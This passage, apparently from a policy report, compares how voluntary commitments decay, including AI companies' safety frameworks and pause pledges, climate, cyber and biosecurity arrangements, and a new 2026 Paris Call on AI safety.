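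Meta tightened its rules without having had a comparable accident. Its 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2026 version added loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or contain a system, and described in more detail how Meta identifies risks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the same index lists it among the companies that weakened their promises to pause. In 2025, Meta had written that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

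Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but the institute's reviewers concluded that the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. All four companies have therefore expanded what they study or report while promising to pause in fewer circumstances.

The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI and its panel includes some of the industry's critics, so its grades call for some caution. The direction of the changes is easier to check than the grades, because the old and new documents are public. The companies now say they could support a pause, but only if many developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

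### Telling dilution from improvement

Companies nearly always describe a revision as an improvement, and a longer document can look stricter than it is. A better test is to imagine particular situations and ask what each version would require the company to do. Applied to two versions of Anthropic's policy, it gives a mixed result:

| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) | Change |
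|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short, and a careless rival has crossed the same threshold | Pause, or proceed after acknowledging the danger and lobbying for regulation | No duty to pause | Somewhat looser |
| Safeguards fall short, and it is unclear how close rivals are | Pause | No duty to pause | Much looser |
| Safeguards fall short, and Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay the most capable models while the lead lasts | Somewhat looser |
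| A model in internal use poses far greater risks than earlier ones | No deadline for a public analysis | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Tighter |
| A rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | No duty to match it | Make a significant effort to match it | Tighter |

By this test, Anthropic weakened its promise of restraint and strengthened its promise of disclosure. There is no neutral way to weigh these changes against each other. People who think Anthropic would never have paused will see a net gain, because they believe it gave up an empty promise and it does produce the reports, while those who think the threat of a broken promise would have made the company more careful will see a loss.

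Under this test, a change can be dilution without being bad judgement. Anthropic may have been right to change its policy, but the promise is still diluted because it now requires less. OpenAI's compulsory monitoring is clearly not dilution, since it requires more of the company in every situation it covers and relaxes no existing requirement.

When comparing the texts is inconclusive, the circumstances of a revision can help. A revision is more suspicious if it comes just as the company nears a threshold, if the company gives no reason for it, or if only the company can check whether it is meeting the new duties. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they want every revision to include a log of the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic already publishes such a log. Its risk reports are harder to check, because outside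 review is required only when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted or when the trust asks for a review.

### From voluntary framework to legal duty

Hardening is the conversion of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, and it has gone further for safety frameworks than for any other AI safety promise. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls hoping that governments with enough political will would treat companies' practices as a "floor" for regulation. Three sets of rules now refer to them:

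| Rules | What a developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, covering at least mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Signing is voluntary, though the AI Act's duties are not |
| California's SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including for models in internal use | Fines of at most $1 million per violation |
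| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company decides most of the contents |

The American laws make it riskier to break a published framework but leave companies largely free to decide what to put in it. A company worried about fines therefore has a reason to promise less, as Raustiala found with governments and binding pollution treaties. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The companies wrote a similar clause into their Seoul commitments.

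Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it sets levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could rewrite them a few weeks later without changing its legal duties.

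Version 3.0 of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy removed its references to cyber operations and to nuclear and radiological weapons. The legally required compliance framework still covers all of them, along with harmful manipulation, and defines a catastrophe in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The law seems to have set a minimum for which risks a company must address, even if it did not determine how.

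Legal duties have not stopped companies from weakening their commitments to pause. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks between February and April 2026, after SB 53 had come into force, and reviewers found weaker pause commitments at all three. Companies also published fuller documents in this period, as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. The laws were meant to make companies publish frameworks and comply with them. They have probably helped with publication, but it is too early to judge compliance, partly because lawyers do not yet know what would count as violating one's own framework. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for the largest developers. At the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI, it is equivalent to 14 cents for a person with $100,000.

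Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as they do for company accounts in the United States. She argues that auditors alone would not be enough, since a company that writes an easy framework will pass an audit of it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescription because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. That is a good reason to keep technical rules out of a statute, but someone other than the companies that have to follow them could still write them. The state laws may also not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

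## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause without leaving the Seoul pledge, and Russia has stayed in the UN's cyber talks while other states accuse it of breaking the norms. Commitments decay in such different ways that sorting them into successes and failures would hide most of what matters. The table further down instead records six things about each of eleven arrangements, using these rules:

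| Column | Rule |
|---|---|
| Standing body | *Yes*: staff whose job includes the commitment, and regular meetings or deadlines. *Part*: a series of meetings or a membership body, without known staff. *No*: neither |
| Outside verification | *Official*: someone other than the promiser has the job of checking members' accounts. *Unofficial*: outsiders have checked systematically on their own initiative. *No*: neither |
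| Scheduled reporting | *Yes* if members are expected to report on their own conduct at fixed intervals |
| Churn | *High* if at least a tenth of participants left or skipped a later round, otherwise *low* |
| Form of decay | Exit, dormancy, non-compliance or dilution, where there is clear evidence of it |
| Present state | *Active* if members were still meeting, reporting or otherwise doing the work in 2026 |

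Each entry describes the strongest version an arrangement ever had, so the US–China dialogue counts even though it stopped meeting in 2017.

| Arrangement | Standing body | Outside verification | Scheduled reporting | Churn | Form of decay | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Yes | Official | Every two years | Low | Non-compliance (late filing), one exit | Active |
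| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) | Yes | Unofficial | Yearly | High | Exit, dilution | Ended in 2025 |
| US–China cyber pledge (2015) | Part | Unofficial | No | Low | Non-compliance, dormancy | Dormant |
| UN cyber norms (2015) | Yes | No | No | Low | Non-compliance | Active |
| Paris Call on cyberspace (2018) | No | No | No | Low | Dormancy | Probably dormant |
| Biological weapons reports (1987) | Yes | No | Yearly | High | Non-compliance, though less than before | Active |
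| Gene-synthesis consortium (2009) | Part | At entry only | No | Low | None clear | Active |
| AI summit declarations (2023) | Part | No | No | High | Dilution | Active |
| White House commitments (2023) | No | Unofficial | No | Low | Unknown | Unclear |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Yes | No | Yearly, since 2025 | High | Some exits | Active |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | No | Unofficial | No | Low | Non-compliance, dilution | Active |

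Some entries are debatable. Hiroshima's high churn may partly reflect late reporting, since some organizations that have not reported again still could. "Ended" describes the banking alliance, not its members' own targets. According to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, five of the six big American banks kept their net-zero goals after leaving, while Wells Fargo dropped its own.

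We can learn little from counting the cases. Four of the five arrangements with a full standing body are active, compared with three of the other six, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the seven active arrangements were picked at random from the eleven, at least four would have a full standing body about 35% of the time. High churn is not a useful predictor here, since three of the four arrangements that have it are active.

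The predictors also overlap. All four arrangements with scheduled reporting also have a standing body, so the table can't separate the effects of the two. Only the Paris Agreement has official checks that continue after a member joins. Comparing pairs of similar commitments is more informative because they differ in fewer other ways.

### The two climate commitments

The Paris Agreement and the banking alliance shared a temperature goal, let members set their own targets, and had staff and regular reports. Both faced a hostile American government in 2025. One state left the agreement, while the alliance closed. Staff and reports therefore can't explain why the other states stayed in the agreement. They do seem to have prevented dormancy, since the alliance's secretariat was still busy a few months before the first big exits.

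The agreement's expert reviews probably don't explain the difference, because reviewers can't judge whether a target is adequate. What members lose by leaving or staying explains more. A state must give a year's notice, whereas all six American banks left within 32 days. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that most formal organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year, which gives the other members time to negotiate. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself, and cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended.

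A waiting period only delays a government that is determined to leave, as the second American exit from the Paris Agreement showed. The consequences of staying probably mattered more. American politicians could threaten a bank that did business in New York, but they had much less power over whether Germany stayed in a climate treaty.

Neither design prevented dilution. The banks voted to loosen their rules, and a government in the Paris Agreement can set itself an easy target without a vote.

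### The two cyber commitments

The US–China pledge had much better measurement than the UN norms but a weaker institution, and it went dormant first. The dialogue stopped when one of the two governments lost interest. The norms survived a failed round of talks in 2017 because the General Assembly could set up new groups to continue the work. A standing forum again seems to protect against dormancy, though the number of members may matter as much, since dozens of governments would have to lose interest before a UN forum emptied.

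Neither arrangement prevented non-compliance. None of the pairs, including this one, is a fair test of verification, because an outside checker's finding never automatically led to a penalty for the offender. The best evidence that verification works is still the oil tanker case, where a ship without proper certification couldn't get insurance.

### The two biosecurity arrangements

A small staff supports states' yearly reports on biological research, which are due on a fixed date. The gene-synthesis consortium has no such staff or deadline, as far as outsiders can tell, but it tests companies before they join. Both arrangements have lasted a long time, so regular reporting can't be necessary for a commitment to survive.

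Reporting changes what outsiders can see. They can work out that about 76 states filed nothing in 2024, the best year on record, but not how many of the consortium's members would fail a screening test today. This is a serious problem for any study that compares published failures, because an arrangement with scheduled reports will tend to look more decayed than one without, even if its members behave better.

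The consortium's entry test should keep out companies that have no working system, but it can't detect whether a member later cuts its screening staff.

### The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code

The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code are the closest match of the four. Both date from 2023, cover similar subjects and are aimed at some of the same companies. The White House commitments depended on officials who left in January 2025. The Hiroshima code was hosted by the OECD, which is outside any one government, and OECD staff kept collecting reports through a year in which G7 leaders gave the code little attention. A host that doesn't depend on the original sponsor seems to help keep commitments from going dormant.

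The reports have not prevented exit, since nine of the first 25 organizations haven't returned. The reports are also too vague to help much in detecting dilution.

Repeating Wang and colleagues' scoring could show whether reporting improves companies' behaviour, as long as researchers allow for existing differences. The six White House signatories that report to the OECD already led the other ten by 30 points. If the six have since gained six points on average and the ten have gained five, reporting could explain about one point of the new 31-point gap, though even that point might come from something else that changed at those six companies.

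### When departures cause decay

Members' departures sometimes cause an organization to collapse, but sometimes the departures and the collapse have the same cause. The end of the Cold War, for example, explains both why founding states left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, and why it later dissolved. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas draw a similar conclusion about OCAM, a group of former French colonies that lost four founders between 1965 and 1974 and dissolved in 1985. Its members disagreed about its purpose and how close to stay to France, and that disagreement apparently caused both the exits and the dissolution.

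Exits can also spread. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other states had left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard this as unusual, because most exits are isolated, but they find that exits by powerful states make others more likely. They add that states leaving together may just share a complaint. Several countries, for instance, left the whaling commission in response to a change in its quota policy rather than to one another's exits.

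Share prices provide the best evidence that exits themselves hurt the banking alliance. Hartanto et al. compared the share price movements of 102 listed banks with what investors would normally expect when banks left between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, leaving made no meaningful difference to the leaver's share price. But on several exit dates, the shares of banks that remained in the alliance lost value. Those shares probably wouldn't have fallen if the exits had only been symptoms of pressure that investors already knew about.

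Investors might also have taken an exit as a sign that the political pressure was worse than they had thought. That pressure was still affecting banks in August 2025, late in the alliance's life, when Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some large EU banks might leave and that their main worry appeared to be an accusation of anti-oil bias in the United States. None of the American banks gave an official reason for leaving, according to Climate Home's *The world’s biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*, so their motives are hard to establish. Churn was probably a symptom of the alliance's decay in December 2024 and had become a cause of it by the following summer.

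Whether a member comes back, as states do in about half of cases, is an imperfect measure of how serious its exit was. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organization's risk of death was lower after temporary exits and, less certainly, higher after permanent ones. This result probably exaggerates how much a member's return helps, because some exits are permanent because the organization died and the state could no longer rejoin it.

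### One leading member or many small ones

The share of members that leave is a poor guide to the damage. The Central European Free Trade Agreement lost 63% of its members to the EU in 2004, but it recruited new ones and carried on. The countries that left were joining a better arrangement, which implied no criticism of the agreement. The banking alliance lost 18 members between October 2024 and July 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments, or about 12% of its peak membership, and had shut down by that October. The banks that left included the largest on Wall Street, whose membership had made joining look normal for a big bank.

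The Paris Agreement also lost its most powerful member, yet the others stayed. *Brexit Domino?*, a study of how exits affect voters abroad, notes that the first American withdrawal "has not sparked strong popular pressure" to leave in other countries.

A leader's exit threatens a commitment most when the value of membership depends on the leader's participation. For AI, this varies with the promise. A company that agrees to delay a dangerous model takes a much bigger risk if its main rival drops out, but losing twenty small signatories would hardly affect it. A promise to publish a yearly report depends less on rivals, because Microsoft's report is no harder to write if OpenAI stops writing one.

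### Members' own interest

One rival explanation is that design matters little and commitments last when members would want to do what they promised anyway. Comparing the banks with the DNA companies helps test this explanation against two of the predictors. The banking alliance had staff, working groups and yearly reports, but its members had little commercial reason to cut off polluting clients. The gene-synthesis consortium has far less formal structure, but its members badly want to avoid a scandal. Only the consortium lasted, which supports the self-interest explanation.

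An article on changemakr.asia, based on interviews with more than 80 executives and activists, argues that the net-zero alliances never made much business sense, so the banks "didn’t need much of a push". This explains why the banks' alliance was fragile, but not why it grew for three and a half years and then fell apart in ten months. In December 2024, membership became more politically damaging, while the banks' commercial interest in lending to oil companies didn't change much.

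Self-interest is also an easy explanation to invent after the fact, because someone can always say that the members of a surviving arrangement must have wanted it. The explanation is useful only if researchers assess members' interests before they know the outcome, for example by checking what companies were doing before they signed.

### How much the promise asks

Anthropic's policy allows an unusually clean comparison, because the company revised two kinds of promise in the same document. Pausing could lose the company its position in the industry, while publishing risk reports takes some staff time. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and strengthened its promise to publish. The company, the board and the outside watchdogs were the same for both promises, so the different outcomes can be explained by what each promise demanded, but not by differences in institutions.

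The banking alliance collapsed even though it demanded little in practice. Sastry and colleagues found that membership changed European banks' lending very little. A commitment's depth seems to predict dilution and non-compliance better than it predicts exit. Members may leave even an easy commitment if belonging becomes embarrassing or legally risky.

### The politics of the leading power

American politics affected most of the arrangements in the table, and the change of government in January 2025 affected several of them at once. They did not all fare equally badly, which suggests that other factors also mattered.

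| Arrangement | What the US government or politicians did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Withdrew | No other state left |
| Banking alliance | Attacked banks for belonging | Closed in October 2025 |
| White House commitments | Cancelled the previous president's AI order | Nobody took over reminding the companies |
| Gene-synthesis consortium | Missed the deadline for a new screening rule | Carried on |
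| AI summits | Refused the 2025 Paris statement | About 60 countries signed without it, and the United States signed the next one |

The arrangements that suffered most were those whose members the US government could punish or whose only sponsor was the White House. So the leading power's politics matter a great deal, but how much damage they do depends partly on how the arrangement is designed. If another country had hosted these arrangements, the banks would still have been exposed to American politicians, but someone might have kept asking AI companies about their 2023 promises.

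Governments may also find informal arrangements easier to leave. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. It belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of them were on the list. Most of the non-UN entries were forums, coalitions and funds that lacked a secretariat, member states or regular full meetings. The administration may have chosen them because they were small and it had little influence in them, rather than because they were informal. Over the past century, states have been no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations, which is some reassurance that adding inspectors to an AI agreement would not drive members away.

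### The threat of legislation

While the American government was promising tougher rules, the DNA companies may have kept screening to head off a law or help shape it. That motive also fits Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, which the company attributed partly to the government's fading interest in safety rules.

But the threat of a law can also weaken a commitment. The banks faced the risk of an antitrust case, which they could reduce by leaving. A law that has passed may protect only the part of a promise that it covers. Since California's SB 53 took effect, for example, companies have published more while weakening their promises to pause.

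Several of the cases can't help us choose between these explanations. The UN norms and the biological weapons reports require little, suit most members and have a permanent forum, so their survival fits almost any theory. No legislature was threatening to replace them either. The White House commitments have the opposite problem, because they lost their sponsor and much of the threat of federal regulation at the same time and never had a standing body.

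### How far eleven cases can go

These arrangements are in the table because they are well known, and arrangements usually become well known by lasting for decades or collapsing dramatically. Thousands of pledges have probably faded without anyone writing about them. The table therefore understates how often pledges go dormant, and it may overstate the risk of mass exits like the banks'.

The cases also overlap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the White House, Seoul and Paris texts and report under the Hiroshima code, so a change in attitude at these three companies could weaken four commitments at once. Members also chose the design of their own commitments, so a good record under inspection may be due more to the members than to the inspections.

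The AI pledges are also young, and none of the AI arrangements marked "active" has yet lasted as long as the banking alliance did. The oldest pledge in the table, the White House commitments, was about three years and four months old in early December 2026. At that age the alliance had 144 members and was still growing, but it closed thirteen months later.

### Applying the table to the Paris Call of November 2026

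| Column | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|
| Standing body | No |
| Outside verification | No (developers promise to support it "where appropriate") |
| Scheduled reporting | No |
| Churn | Too early to say |
| Form of decay | None yet |
| Present state | New |

Of the cases in the table, the new call most resembles the White House commitments and the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace, which also began with many signatories and no staff or reporting schedule. Few signatories have publicly left either one. The best guess is therefore that the new call will go dormant while keeping most of its signatories. Leaving would attract bad publicity and achieve little, and the text already contains so many qualifiers that nobody needs to dilute it.

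This guess could be wrong for several reasons. The signatories named the international network of AI testing institutes as a possible host, though they only "recognize the role" it could play and did not appoint it. Britain, which signed, will chair the G20 in 2027, and 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that AI will be at the top of its agenda. There is also some threat of legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries behind September's appeal for mandatory testing, one more than the Finnish president's office listed. Companies may want a common framework in place before those governments write their own.

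An early risk is that the call will lose its sponsor. Macron's term ends in May 2027, six months after the launch, and the White House commitments show what can happen when a promise is tied to one administration.

The call contains no deadlines, so the dates below are only convenient times to check on it.

| By | Sign of life | Sign of decay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2027 | The signatories name a host for the shared repository and publish one agreed list of members | Nobody has the job, and governments' lists still disagree |
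| Summer 2027 | The new French president puts an official in charge of the call | The French government stops mentioning it |
| Geneva AI summit, 2027 | Officials present a draft of the common evaluation framework | A new declaration promises common evaluation again, with no draft |
| 9 November 2027 | The signatories hold a second meeting, and at least two developers publish findings in the same format | No meeting takes place, or the repository only links to documents that companies had already published |
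| G20 summit, 2027 | Members, including the United States and China, endorse common testing standards | The AI text is mostly about adoption and investment |
| 9 May 2028 | Companies and governments agree on how to classify serious incidents | Signatories learn about one another's incidents from the press |
| 9 November 2028 | The same developers publish a second round of findings, and someone lists those that did not | Fewer developers publish than in the first round, or a softer text replaces the call |

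A named host is probably the most informative early sign that a commitment will last, given how differently the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code fared. The second round of findings will be better evidence than the first, because companies may publish once for the publicity.

The number of signatories will probably rise because the call is open to new endorsements, but ten more governments without frontier developers would mean little. Google, Meta, the United States or China joining would be a real gain. The withdrawal of OpenAI, Anthropic or France would be more serious than the loss of several smaller signatories, since each is a founder and a leading member.

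A quiet first two years would not show that a commitment has decayed, because the 2018 call's working groups didn't start until two years after its launch. But nothing substantial seems to have followed their results, so a late burst of activity is weak evidence that a commitment will last unless there is a second burst.
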